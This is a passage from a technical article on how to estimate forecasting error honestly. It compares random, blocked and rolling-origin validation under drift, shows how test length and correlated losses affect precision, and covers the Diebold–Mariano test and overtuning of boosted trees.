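To find where the ranking changes, Schnaubelt varied the decline in the coefficients from 0 to 30%, using linear regression and 10,000 rows. When the decline was below about 6%, random folds, blocked folds and rolling-origin evaluation gave similar results, and only the last-block test, a single test on the last 10% of the data, was worse. Between 6% and 18%, the rolling-origin methods were most accurate. Above 18%, the last-block test was best, because only the most recent rows still resembled the future. When the models had to predict only whether the next value would be higher or lower, cross-validation remained competitive up to a decline of about 15%.

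Schnaubelt then fixed the decline at 10% and varied the length of the series from 250 to 50,000 rows. Below about 2,000 rows, cross-validation was the most accurate, especially with blocked folds. This follows from the formula, because the loss from limited data shrinks as rows are added and the loss from drift does not. As a series grows, it therefore matters less that the tested model has nearly as many training rows as the final one, and more that the test lies close to the future.

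The 2,000-row crossover depends on how the series gets longer and on the model. In these simulations, a longer series has more rows within the same total change, as when a shop records its sales every hour instead of every day, whereas a shop that keeps daily records for longer also accumulates more change. The random forest gained more from additional data than linear regression or the neural network did, so a test that trains it on a fraction of the rows will overstate its error by more.

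### A test on share prices

Schnaubelt repeated the comparison on the companies in the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 2015. Each of the 1,000 runs used data on 250 of the companies over about five years. The features were a share's past returns over 31 periods, from one day to 240 days, and the target was whether the share would do better than the median share the next day. Each run had 250,000 rows after the first 240 days were set aside for computing features.

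The table shows the mean squared difference between the estimated and true rates of wrong predictions, in units of 10⁻⁴. The last column gives the random forest's bias in percentage points.

| Method | Logistic regression | Random forest | Bias, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.58 | 1.07 | −0.89 |
| Blocked folds | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.41 |
| Rolling origin, next block | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
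| Rolling origin, all later data | 0.34 | 0.28 | −0.17 |
| Last 10% only | 0.47 | 0.42 | −0.19 |

All the methods underestimated the future error, random folds by the most. For the random forest, random folds were typically off by 1.04 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for rolling origins scored on all later data. That half-point difference matters to a trader hoping to earn money from the forecasts, because models of this kind typically get about 54% of their predictions right, and half a point is an eighth of their four-point advantage over guessing.

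The random forest's bias under random folds was also much larger than that of logistic regression (−0.50) or the neural network (−0.43). A likely reason is that information leaks between series that share a shock. Comparing each share with the median removes market-wide movements but not industry movements, and linear models are much less able than a forest to exploit industry movements.

### Real series from many fields

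Simulations show the effect of a known kind of drift, but real series change in several ways at once. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2020) used 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology. Each had at least 500 values, and the longest were cut to 4,000. A statistical test classed 97 as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. The last 30% of each series stood in for the future, and models forecast one step ahead using only past values of the series.

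Eleven methods estimated the errors of a random forest, a penalised linear regression and Cubist, which divides the rows by rules and fits a linear equation within each rule. The main results below are for Cubist, and the other two models gave similar results.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič first repeated an older experiment on three kinds of simulated stationary series with 200 values each. Blocked cross-validation again beat a single chronological split. Rolling-origin evaluation, which the older experiment had not included, also did well, and a version of it had the best average rank on two of the three kinds. So part of the earlier advantage of cross-validation came from using many test blocks instead of one.

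On the 97 stationary real series, blocked cross-validation had the best average rank, and random folds were among the worst methods. On the 77 non-stationary series, a chronological holdout repeated at ten random dates did best, followed by blocked cross-validation, and random folds came last. The ranks varied widely from series to series, so none of these methods is a safe choice for every series.

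The repeated holdout picks a random date, trains on the stretch before it (60% of the available data) and tests on the next 10%. Its larger training sets probably contributed more to its success than the random dates did. The study's rolling-origin evaluation cut the data into ten blocks and trained its first model on only one of them. For the shortest series, that model had about 35 training rows, while every model in the repeated holdout had about 210. The holdout's test periods were also closer to the future, since they all lay in the last 40% of the data. A rolling-origin evaluation that starts testing after the first 60% of the data would also have large training sets and late test periods.

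Most methods overestimated the error on the real series. The exceptions were random folds, random folds with the neighbours of test rows removed, and two methods that update the model after every observation. The last two keep time order, so leakage cannot explain why they underestimated the error. A more likely reason is that the models they test are never more than one row old, while the model in the stand-in future grows older throughout the last 30% of the series. This is an argument for refitting at the same rate in a test as in real use.

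The 2019 preprint of *Evaluating time series forecasting models* reached a different result for stationary series. Random folds had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series among its 62 real series. But nine of the 31 were prices of aerospace shares from the same four years, so they were hardly independent. The journal version, with almost three times as many series, is the better guide. The preprint had also described every kind of cross-validation as too optimistic, and the journal version revised this for blocked cross-validation.

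The two studies' results on series length are compatible. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič increased the data available for estimation in 90 real series from 100 values to 900, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed, but this whole range lies below Schnaubelt's crossover at 2,000 rows. The preprint's experiment had gone up to 3,000 values and also showed no effect, but it used simulated stationary series, which have no drift and so give no reason to expect a crossover. Neither study shows what happens on real, drifting series with many thousands of rows.

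### Time-ordered tweets

In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018) ran a similar comparison for sentiment classification. Native speakers labelled almost 1.5 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws boundaries between classes, on the first 10,000 tweets in a language, then on the first 20,000, and so on. Each time, they used the next 10,000 tweets as the future, which gave 138 tests in total.

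The performance measure was Krippendorff's Alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 on the future tweets. A positive number in the table means that a method overestimated the classifier's performance.

| Method | Median difference in Alpha |
|---|---|
| Random folds | +0.046 |
| Blocked folds, each with a similar mix of labels | +0.009 |
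| 20 tests in time order, nine parts training to one part test | −0.020 |
| 10 tests in time order, two parts training to one part test | −0.031 |

Random folds were clearly worse than blocked folds, while the best blocked and best time-ordered methods did not differ significantly. The time-ordered tests overestimated the future error because they trained on shorter stretches of data, and the version with the smallest share of training data overestimated it the most.

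Tweets do not have lag features, and one tweet rarely determines the next, so neighbouring rows are much less alike than in a series of daily sales. Random folds were still too optimistic, because new topics and words appear over time and the folds let the classifier learn them from tweets written on the same days as the test tweets.

The results vary a lot between languages, which the medians don't show. In English, Portuguese and the combined Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian data, random folds came closest to the true performance. For Portuguese, where the topics changed radically, the median difference was −0.015 for random folds and between −0.040 and −0.085 for every other method. Random folds make a classifier look better than it is, and here this seems to have offset something that made every method underestimate performance. Errors can cancel by chance in this way on any one data set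 and make an unsound test look accurate.

### What carries over to boosted trees

None of these three studies used gradient-boosted trees. The most similar models were the random forest, which also predicts a constant in each leaf, and Cubist, which can combine several models in a way that resembles boosting.

The random forest results suggest that the choice of method matters at least as much for boosted trees as for linear models. In the share-price test, random folds were nearly twice as biased for the forest as for logistic regression. In the simulations where the mean jumped, a rolling-origin evaluation scored on the next block had a typical error of 0.105 in R² for linear regression and 0.168 for the forest. A forest, like boosted trees, cannot follow a series to a new level as a linear model can, so its future error depends heavily on whether the series leaves the training range, which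 no test on past data can determine.

Cubist's results carry over less well to boosted trees because its rules end in linear equations, which can follow a trend where boosted trees cannot. On a rising series, blocked folds would therefore estimate the error of boosted trees much less accurately than they did Cubist's.

The simulations and the study of real series also used only recent lags as features and forecast one step ahead. Forecasters who use boosted trees usually add calendar columns and long rolling averages, pool many products and forecast weeks ahead, which gives random folds more ways to leak. The experiments therefore probably understate how overoptimistic random folds are for a typical boosted model.

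Later work with boosted trees has mostly addressed other questions. Cerqueira and colleagues added XGBoost in 2021, but they studied how to choose between models and pooled the results across all of them, so their experiment does not show whether error estimates are worse for XGBoost than for the other models. The holdout repeated at random dates had estimated errors best on changing series, but it was among the weaker methods for choosing a model. The models it chose were typically 0.35% worse than the best available one, compared with 0.28% for rolling-origin evaluation.

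*Streamlined Framework for Agile Forecasting Model Development towards Efficient Inventory Management* (2023) sampled 3,000 configurations of LightGBM on retail data. Validation in time order found settings that also worked on the later test period, except on Walmart's data, where the best validation score did not carry over. The paper attributes this to the fact that such validation tests forecasts of later dates but not whether a configuration suits other series, so it combined the method with K-fold cross-validation. *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting* (2023) addressed drift through training. Its baselines include LightGBM models fitted to each full series or to its last 200 points, with and without extra weight on recent rows. Each of these would need its own error estimate, because fitting a model to 200 recent points reduces the error from drift but increases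 the error from limited data.

The sensor study described earlier comes closest to a direct test on boosted trees, with its forecasts of electricity use in ten buildings. If the last 30% of its record stands in for the future, the R² estimated from five successive folds in time order was at least as far from the actual R² as the estimate from random folds, but in the opposite direction. This comparison is rough because the random folds also drew on that last 30%. But it fits the results on the 174 changing and stable series, where rolling-origin evaluation with a very early first origin was less accurate than the repeated holdout.

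## How large the test set must be

Much of the scatter in Schnaubelt's error estimates depends on the length of the test period. A test error is an average of daily losses, so if those losses vary widely, a four-week average can be far from next year's average even if neither the series nor the model changes.

### The variance of an average loss

Let σ be the standard deviation of the daily loss and $\rho_k$ the correlation between losses k days apart. If the losses were independent, their average over n days would have variance σ²/n. Correlated losses add a term for every pair of days, and n − k pairs lie k days apart, so

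$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar L)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho_k\Big].$$

With two days and a correlation of 0.5, the bracket equals 1.5, so the two days tell the forecaster as much about the average as 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 independent days would. Dividing n by the bracket in this way gives the effective number of test days. Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, work this out for climate records whose correlation fades geometrically, from ρ at one day to ρ² at two days and so on. In a long test the bracket then approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which gives

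$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

Suppose a model's MAE is 10 loaves, the daily loss has a standard deviation of 8, and ρ is 0.5. The standard deviation of 8 is realistic because, if errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the absolute error is about three-quarters of its mean. A 28-day test has 9.3 effective days, so the standard error is 8/√9.3 = 2.6. The 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or ±5.1, so the forecaster knows only that the MAE is between about 5 and 15. With 365 days, the interval is ±1.4.

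| Test days | Effective days, ρ = 0.5 | Interval, ρ = 0 | Interval, ρ = 0.5 | Interval, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 9 | ±3.0 | ±5.1 | ±8.9 |
| 91 | 30 | ±1.6 | ±2.8 | ±4.9 |
| 365 | 122 | ±0.8 | ±1.4 | ±2.5 |
| 730 | 243 | ±0.6 | ±1.0 | ±1.7 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many test days. The number of days needed also depends on the correlation between losses, which is weaker than the correlation between errors. In the earlier three-day example, errors from neighbouring origins had a correlation of 0.66. If those errors are normally distributed, their squares have a correlation of about 0.44. Both correlations rise with longer horizons, because more of the same unexpected changes affect neighbouring forecasts.

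In practice the forecaster must estimate ρ from the same short test set. Zwiers and von Storch found in simulations that significance tests using an estimated ρ produced too many false positives and became reliable only above about 30 effective observations. For the bakery, that means about 90 days.

A forecaster who uses rolling origins can avoid estimating ρ. The 13-origin layout gives 13 average losses, one for each 28-day window. Each window is much longer than the time over which losses stay correlated, so the averages are nearly independent, and the standard error of their mean is their standard deviation divided by √13. In the example, this gives an interval of about ±1.5, using Student's t distribution because there are only 13 averages. The method works whatever the pattern of correlation inside each window.

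### More series add less than they seem to

A retailer that forecasts 1,000 products has 28,000 losses after only 28 days. But products share heatwaves, holidays and delivery failures, so their losses rise and fall together. If the losses of m series have an average same-day correlation of r, they contain as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent series. With r = 0.1, 1,000 series count as 9.9. The first 100 series already count as 9.2, and no number of series can count as more than 1/r = 10.

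If this holds on every day and ρ is still 0.5, the 28,000 losses amount to about 92 independent ones, so the interval for the average error is ±1.6. Testing a single series for 365 days gives a slightly narrower interval, ±1.4, from only 365 losses. Shared shocks can also last longer than those that affect one product, which would make the 28-day test even less precise.

The easiest way to allow for dependence between the losses is to average them over all series on each day and treat the daily averages as one series. A standard formula that treats all 28,000 losses as independent would give an interval of ±0.09.

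Weather forecasters have the same problem with the many scores they compute for each forecast. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (Geer, 2015) found that, in forecasts at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, scores for wind, temperature and pressure patterns at different altitudes were so closely related that the whole set for three to ten days ahead amounted to about four independent tests, two for each hemisphere.

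### Comparing two models on the same days

Choosing between two models usually takes fewer days than measuring the error of either, provided that both forecast the same days. If a festival surprises both models, it raises both losses, and most of the effect cancels in the difference. If both losses have standard deviation σ and their correlation is c, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(L_1-L_2)=2\sigma^2(1-c).$$

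With σ = 8 and c = 0.9, the difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of 3.6. Measuring one model's MAE to within ±0.5 loaves would take about 2,950 days at ρ = 0.5. Measuring the difference between the two models' MAEs that precisely would take about 590 days, a fifth as many. The advantage disappears when c falls to 0.5, and below that the difference is noisier than either loss. c could be that low when the forecaster compares boosted trees with a very different baseline, such as persistence.

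Differences also tend to be less autocorrelated than losses. Geer compared the Centre's forecasting system with a version that lacked one of its seven satellite instruments of the same type, using 1,885 forecasts over two and a half years. The score was the RMSE of five-day forecasts of a standard pressure pattern over the northern hemisphere. Scores of forecasts one day apart had a correlation of 0.6, while the differences between the two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.07. With a correlation of 0.07, the example would need about 226 days instead of 590.

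Removing the instrument raised the error by about 0.5%. Geer divided the record into 31 months of 60 forecasts each, and in 9 of them removing the instrument seemed to make no difference or to help. To measure how much of this was chance, Geer ran the original system with a change that altered only the rounding of some sums. Over single months, this change appeared to worsen the forecasts by as much as 2%. A forecaster can run the same check on boosted trees that sample rows or columns at random by fitting the same model twice with different random seeds.

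Geer calculated how long a test must be before an observed change of a given size counts as statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Change in error | Forecasts needed, two a day | Days of testing | Days of testing, one forecast a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 | 14 | 20 |
| 1% | 108 | 54 | 84 |
| 0.5% | 424 | 212 | 327 |
| 0.25% | 1,690 | 845 | 1,301 |

Forecasting once a day would need fewer forecasts, because they are less correlated and each one adds more information, but it would need more days. If past days are limited, as they are for most retailers, it is better to use closely spaced origins and allow for the correlation than to space the origins out.

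These lengths are minimums. With 424 forecasts, a true improvement of exactly 0.5% would produce a significant result only about half the time, because chance makes the observed improvement smaller than the true one as often as larger. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many forecasts. According to *Detecting improvements in forecast correlation skill*, a widely used test for seasonal climate forecasts wastes data by treating the two competing systems as independent. The paper's main examples suggest that even a better test needs about 40 years of past forecasts.

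### The Diebold–Mariano test

In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for comparing two forecasts. It tests whether the average difference in loss is larger than chance would explain.

1. For each of T forecasts, compute the loss difference $d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t})$, where $e_{1t}$ and $e_{2t}$ are the two models' errors.
2. Compute the average difference $\bar d$.
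3. Estimate its variance, allowing for autocorrelation. With h the horizon and $\hat\gamma_j$ the covariance between differences j steps apart, $\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of good h-step forecasts share no surprises beyond that distance.
4. Compute $DM = \sqrt{T}\,\bar d/\hat\omega$, and call the difference significant at the 5% level if this is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

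In small samples this test finds too many differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a corrected version,

$$MDM=\sqrt{T+1-2h+\frac{h(h-1)}{T}}\;\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega},$$

and compared it with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which sets a higher bar than 1.96 when T is small.

On the bakery's four test days, the two-tree model had an MAE of 3.25 loaves, and repeating last week's sales had an MAE of 1.25. The daily differences in absolute error were −0.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 0.5, with an average of 2.0 and $\hat\omega$ = 2.29. The original statistic is 1.75, with a two-sided p-value of about 8%. The corrected statistic is 1.51, and its p-value, with three degrees of freedom, is 23%. So four days are not enough to show that last week's sales are the better forecast, even though the tree model's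 error was 2.6 times as large. For one-step forecasts, the corrected test is identical to the ordinary paired t-test.

At long horizons, the variance estimate in step 3 can be negative, and then the test has no result. In simulations by Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, the estimate for forecasts six steps ahead was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% of the time with eight. With 28 forecasts at a 28-day horizon, the estimate is always exactly zero because the sample covariances cancel.

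One suggested remedy is to treat a negative variance estimate as zero and declare the difference significant. In the worst simulated cases, this produced false positives almost half the time instead of the intended 10%. For horizons beyond one step, Harvey and colleagues recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone. It uses stricter thresholds and estimates the variance from the slowest fluctuations in the loss differences, so the estimate is always positive. For one-step forecasts, they still prefer the corrected Diebold–Mariano test, which detected real differences more often.

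In an example of current practice, *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) compares models over 730 test days, using the corrected statistic and a variance estimate that includes covariances up to seven days apart to allow for the weekly cycle. The estimate gives less weight to more distant covariances, which keeps it positive. In the 2017 simulations, the same kind of weighting gave far too many false positives with small samples and long horizons, but 730 days is not a small sample.

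The test assumes that the loss differences are stationary. If one model is better in winter and the other in summer, a test on winter data will correctly identify the better winter model, but the forecaster may wrongly use it all year.

### Covering a full seasonal cycle

All the intervals above describe chance variation around the average loss for the kind of period tested, and do not account for seasons the test left out. In Geer's record, the error of the five-day forecast reached 65 metres in winter and sometimes fell to 20 metres in summer, so a long summer test would give a precise figure that is far too low for the year, no matter how many series it included.

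Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* and found that many studies tested new methods on only four weeks, one from each season. They object that researchers could pick weeks that suit their method. Even randomly chosen weeks may not represent their seasons, because one winter week can be sunny and windy and the next neither. Four weeks will also usually miss rare events with large effects on prices, such as several power plants closing for maintenance at once. Lago and colleagues recommend testing on at least a year, and their own benchmark uses two. Zanotti also chose a test period of about one year, so that the comparison of refitting schedules would not depend on the season.

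A one-year test set for a retailer includes only one Christmas. It gives December the right weight in the average error, but it can't show how much the error varies from one December to the next. Even two years of testing would give very little evidence about a period that may matter more to the business than any other.

### Test days or training days

In a single chronological split, the model can't train on the days used for testing. If the retailer with 1,096 days of sales tested on the last 365, the model would train on only two-thirds of the data and would be, on average, half a year old when it made its forecasts. Testing on the last 28 days would hold out less than 3% of the data, but the interval would widen from ±1.4 to ±5.1.

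Rolling-origin evaluation largely avoids the choice between more training data and more test data, because most test days become training days for later origins. In the 13-origin layout, the models train on 900 days on average, or 82% of the data, and the test sets together still cover 364 days.

In Schnaubelt's simulations, a longer test set gave less variable estimates of linear regression's performance on stationary series. Testing on the last 10% of the 8,000 available rows gave R² estimates with a variance of 0.087 × 10⁻², and testing on the last 30% reduced the variance to 0.046 × 10⁻².

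Three times as many test rows might be expected to cut the variance to a third, but it fell only to 53%. The likely reason is that Schnaubelt compared each estimate with the error on the 2,000 rows that stood in for the future, and this error is noisy too. If both kinds of noise shrink in proportion to the number of rows, the variance should fall to

$$\frac{1/2400+1/2000}{1/800+1/2000}=0.52$$

of its former value, which is almost exactly what happened. The same calculation predicts a variance of 0.035 × 10⁻² for rolling origins scored on the next block, which together test 4,800 rows, and the simulations gave 0.034 × 10⁻². On a stationary series, then, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many rows the test covers.

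When drift is strong, a shorter test set estimates the error more accurately than a longer one. The table shows the mean squared difference between the estimated and true error for linear regression, in units of 10⁻².

| What changes | Last 10% | Last 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (stationary) | 0.087 | 0.046 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 0.119 | 0.088 |
| Coefficients change in random jumps | 0.727 | 0.977 |
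| Coefficients follow a random walk | 0.944 | 1.433 |
| Mean changes in random jumps | 1.090 | 1.638 |

With a mild, steady decline, the longer test was still more accurate overall. It was more biased, because its rows were older on average and the model had trained on less recent data, but the reduction in noise outweighed this. With jumps or a random walk, the error from using older rows outweighed the benefit of having more rows. On the share-price data, the longer test was more accurate for all three models, and for the random forest it lowered the mean squared difference from 0.42 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.33 × 10⁻⁴. Share prices drift, but daily returns are so noisy that having more rows helped more than having only recent ones.

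## Tuning and early stopping without spoiling the error estimate

If a forecaster tries dozens of settings for boosted trees and uses the same days both to pick the winner and to measure its error, the measured error will be too low, even when the test period is long enough to measure a single model precisely. The usual protection is to choose settings on a validation set and keep a separate test set untouched until the choice is final.

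### What boosted trees take from a validation set

The fitting algorithm finds the thresholds and leaf values, but the forecaster has to choose the number of trees, their maximum depth, the learning rate, and the features they can use. A tree can have at most 8 leaves at depth 3 and 256 at depth 8. The learning rate is the fraction of each tree's correction that the model adds. If every round corrected the same leaves, making 90% of the full correction would take 22 rounds at a rate of 0.1 and 45 at a rate of 0.05. For this reason, LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning* advises raising the learning rate when reducing the number of trees.

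The review *The Evolution of Boosting Algorithms* (2014) treats the number of trees as the main setting to tune. Training error cannot reveal the right number, because it usually keeps falling as trees are added. Early stopping uses the validation set instead:

1. Add one tree.
2. Compute the loss on the validation set.
3. Stop if the loss has not reached a new low for a fixed number of rounds, called the patience.
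4. Keep only the trees up to the best round.

If the patience is 10 and the validation loss is lowest at round 140, training ends at round 150. XGBoost's standard training function returns all 150 trees, according to XGBoost's *Python Package Introduction*, so the forecaster has to select the first 140. If the forecaster supplies several data sets, XGBoost uses the last one for early stopping. Someone who lists the training, validation and test sets in that order to monitor the loss on all three therefore uses the test set to choose the number of trees.

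Validation losses are noisy, so a short patience may end training after a random rise in the loss. *ScoreStop* (2026) compared stopping rules on simulated tables with 2,000 training rows, 500 validation rows and at most 2,000 trees. A new rule based on a statistical test of the gradients performed about as well as ordinary early stopping when the patience was small, but ordinary early stopping mostly did better when the patience was large.

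### How a leaky validation set lets boosting run too long

Suppose the bakery forecasts the total of the next seven days' sales, and daily sales are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 4 loaves. The best possible forecast is the mean. The only feature is the date, and the learning rate is 0.1. Every third row goes into the validation set, and each leaf of each tree covers three consecutive days, with the validation row in the middle.

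After m rounds, the model's prediction has moved a fraction λ = 1 − 0.9^m of the way from the overall mean to the leaf's average. Neighbouring weekly totals share most of their days, so the squared error on the validation rows averages 16(7 − 12λ + 6λ²). Future dates all fall into the last leaf. Once their seven-day windows no longer overlap those of the training rows, that leaf's average carries no information about them, and the squared error averages 16(7 + 6λ²).

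| Trees | RMSE on validation rows (loaves) | RMSE on future dates (loaves) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 14.4 |

The validation error falls with every round, so early stopping never triggers, while the error on future data rises by 36%. If the validation rows came after the training rows, with a gap between them, the first tree would already raise the validation error, and the best number of trees would be zero. Real tables also contain useful features, so the effect is usually smaller, but trees that split on closeness in time still lower the error on a leaky validation set.

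Comparing training and test scores, a common check for overfitting, does not detect leakage from a random split. Chittamuru and colleagues found that the two scores were close for every model under a random split, but far apart for the tree ensembles under a chronological one. Tuning can fit a model to such leaks as easily as adding trees can. *TabReD* describes a public data set on hand gestures whose random split leaks, and warns that overtuned models easily exploit the leak.

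### Why the winning score is too good

Even on a clean validation set, the lowest score among many settings tends to underestimate that setting's true error. Suppose 50 settings all have a true MAE of 10 loaves, and each is scored on a year of daily forecasts, which gives a standard error of about 0.7. If the noise in their scores is independent and normal, the lowest score lies on average 2.25 standard errors below the true MAE, or about 2.25 × 0.7 = 1.6 loaves. The selected setting therefore scores around 8.4, although it forecasts no better than the others.

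In practice, the noise is correlated across settings, because they all forecast the same days and share most of their unexpected errors. If the scores have a correlation of c, the part of the noise that can change the settings' ranking has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(1 − c).

| Settings tried | Winner's advantage, independent scores | Winner's advantage, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
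| 50 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Tuning is still worthwhile when the settings differ in true error. Suppose their true errors have a mean of 10 loaves and a standard deviation of 0.7, the same as that of the independent noise in the scores. The setting with the lowest score out of 50 then has a score of about 7.8 and a true error of about 8.9, while the best setting has a true error of about 8.4. Tuning has lowered the error by about 1.1 loaves, half the 2.2 loaves implied by the score.

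Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections, mostly on ordinary tabular data. In about 60% of the runs, the final setting did as well on separate test data as any setting that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first setting tried. These shares exclude runs in which tuning barely improved the test score.

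They examined one collection more closely, trying 500 random settings per run. For XGBoost on 500 rows, with a fifth held out for validation and accuracy as the score, they estimated from a regression model that the winning score was about 4.2 percentage points too high and that the chosen setting was about 1.5 points worse than the best one tried. These estimates drop to about 2.1 and 0.9 points with five-fold cross-validation, and to about 1.6 and 0.5 points with 5,000 rows and a single holdout.

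CatBoost was even more prone to overtuning than XGBoost in that collection, and a penalised linear model was the least prone. But in two of the other collections, boosted trees were among the more robust models, so the evidence does not show that they are always easy to overtune.

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) makes the point that preprocessing choices count as tuning attempts, just as depth and learning rate do. For a forecaster, that includes trying different lag lists, rolling averages and ways of treating holidays, and keeping whichever scored best.

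### Tuning on earlier origins and testing on later ones

The retailer with 1,096 days of sales can avoid the bias by giving tuning and testing a year each:

1. Reserve the 13 origins from 1 January to 3 December 2025 for testing.
2. Place 13 tuning origins in the year before, 28 days apart, from 3 January to 4 December 2024. The last one scores the days up to 1 January 2025, and the first test day is 2 January.
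3. For each candidate setting, fit the trees at every tuning origin and record the error on the next 28 days after each round. Average the 13 curves and note the number of trees at the lowest point.
4. Choose the setting with the lowest point, and fix everything, including the features and the number of trees.
5. Refit with those settings at each of the 13 test origins and score the next 28 days. Do this once, and report the result.
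6. Fit the same settings to all 1,096 days and use that model for the real forecast.

With 50 settings, tuning takes 650 fits, the test takes 13 and the final model takes one. Tuning on only the last four origins of 2024, similar to the four windows that the M5 winner used, would reduce the total from 664 fits to 214.

Step 3 averages the curves because stopping at each origin's own best round causes two problems. Each fold's number of trees would be chosen on the same days used to score it, which makes the error estimate too low. The final model would also have no number of trees to use, since there are no later data to tell when to stop. *OGBoost* (2025), which describes boosting software for ordered categories, includes a similar method that averages the loss over several folds and then fits one model to all the training data. In its example, the model ranked a 0.820 share of pairs correctly,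 against 0.818 with a single validation set, a small but statistically significant difference.

The first tuning model in 2024 trains on only 368 days, and the final one trains on 1,096. More data can usually support more trees, so some forecasters add trees for the final fit. They should apply the same rule at the test origins, or the test will measure a different procedure from the one they use.

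The score from step 5 has a standard error of around 0.7 loaves, but selection has not biased it. If the retailer dislikes the result, changes a lag feature and runs step 5 again, 2025 becomes part of the tuning data.

The drawback is that the 2025 data can't inform the choice of settings. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which holding out an extra set for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for tuning. A retailer can reduce this problem by retuning at each test origin on the origins before it. That tests the whole routine of tuning and forecasting, but multiplies the number of model fits.

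### Which evaluation method picks the best model

In their experiment on 3,111 series, Cerqueira and colleagues also looked at short and long series separately. Most of the series (2,937) were daily ones from the M4 competition, the predecessor of M5. The table gives the median loss for each selection method, which is how much higher the RMSE of the chosen model was than that of the best of the 50 candidates.

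| Method for choosing | 371 series under 1,000 values | 2,740 longer series |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling origin, expanding window | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Rolling origin, sliding window | 1.70% | 0.28% |
| Blocked folds | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Blocked folds with a gap | 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Random folds | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Holdout at ten random dates | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Single chronological split | 2.25% | 0.51% |

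A single chronological split was clearly the worst way to choose, probably because it relies on one stretch of data. The other methods differed little compared with the variation between series. For most of them, the middle half of all 3,111 losses spanned 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. The sliding window did badly on short series, where each of its models trained on a tenth of the available data.

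Cerqueira and colleagues also tried averaging each model's rank across folds instead of its error, so that one fold with a very large error would count for less. Overall this made little difference. On short series, it helped most with a rolling-origin test that leaves out a whole block of data between the training and test periods, reducing the loss from 1.48% to 1.36%.

The experiment included XGBoost as a single candidate, with settings from an automatic search, so it doesn't show whether tuning on random folds would give a good depth or number of trees for boosting.

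### XGBoost's lead on later test data

*TabReD* compared time-based and shuffled splits on eight tables from industrial tasks, with three splits of each kind and 15 random starts. The four models were XGBoost, a plain neural network, a neural network with a richer encoding of numerical inputs, and a model that looks up similar training rows.

In *TabReD*, XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six of the eight tables when the test rows came from a later period. The paper suggests that boosted trees may be less robust to change over time and may do better on shuffled rows partly by exploiting leaks. Scores also varied more between random starts on the later test rows.

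XGBoost remained among the best models. In the full comparison on later test data, its average rank of 2.9 was better than the 3.8 of the best single neural network, though an ensemble of such networks reached 2.4. On one dataset, which records whether shoppers redeemed a discount offer, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.576 and the plain neural network had 0.602. A team that compared boosted trees with neural networks only on shuffled rows could overestimate the advantage of the trees.

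### Random validation rows with a test set in the future

TabReD's standard procedure splits the rows in time order into training, validation and test sets. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the same test period but drew the validation rows at random from the whole period before it. This improved test performance by an average of 2.2% across 11 kinds of model, measured as higher AUC or lower RMSE.

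Cai and Ye give two reasons. First, a chronological split uses the newest rows for validation, so the model never trains on the data most like the test period. In experiments with three neural networks, moving the training rows up to the test period while keeping the same validation and test sets improved results by 1.62%. Second, if the validation rows come right after the training rows but the test rows lie much further ahead, validation favours settings that suit short-range forecasts. Using validation rows at a distance closer to that of the test rows improved results by 0.59%.

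They then proposed a split that needs no random draw. It validates on the oldest data and trains on everything after it, up to the start of the test period. Training rows are about as far in time from the validation rows as from the test rows, but in the opposite direction. This assumes that the data change at about the same rate throughout. Validating on older data made results 0.91% worse in the neural-network experiments, which was less than the gain from training on newer rows.

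The appendix gives the results for boosted trees on each table. Excluding two of the tables, house prices and discount offers, changes the averages considerably.

| | XGBoost | CatBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, random validation, all eight tables | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Gain, random validation, without the two tables | −0.1% | 0.3% | −0.1% |
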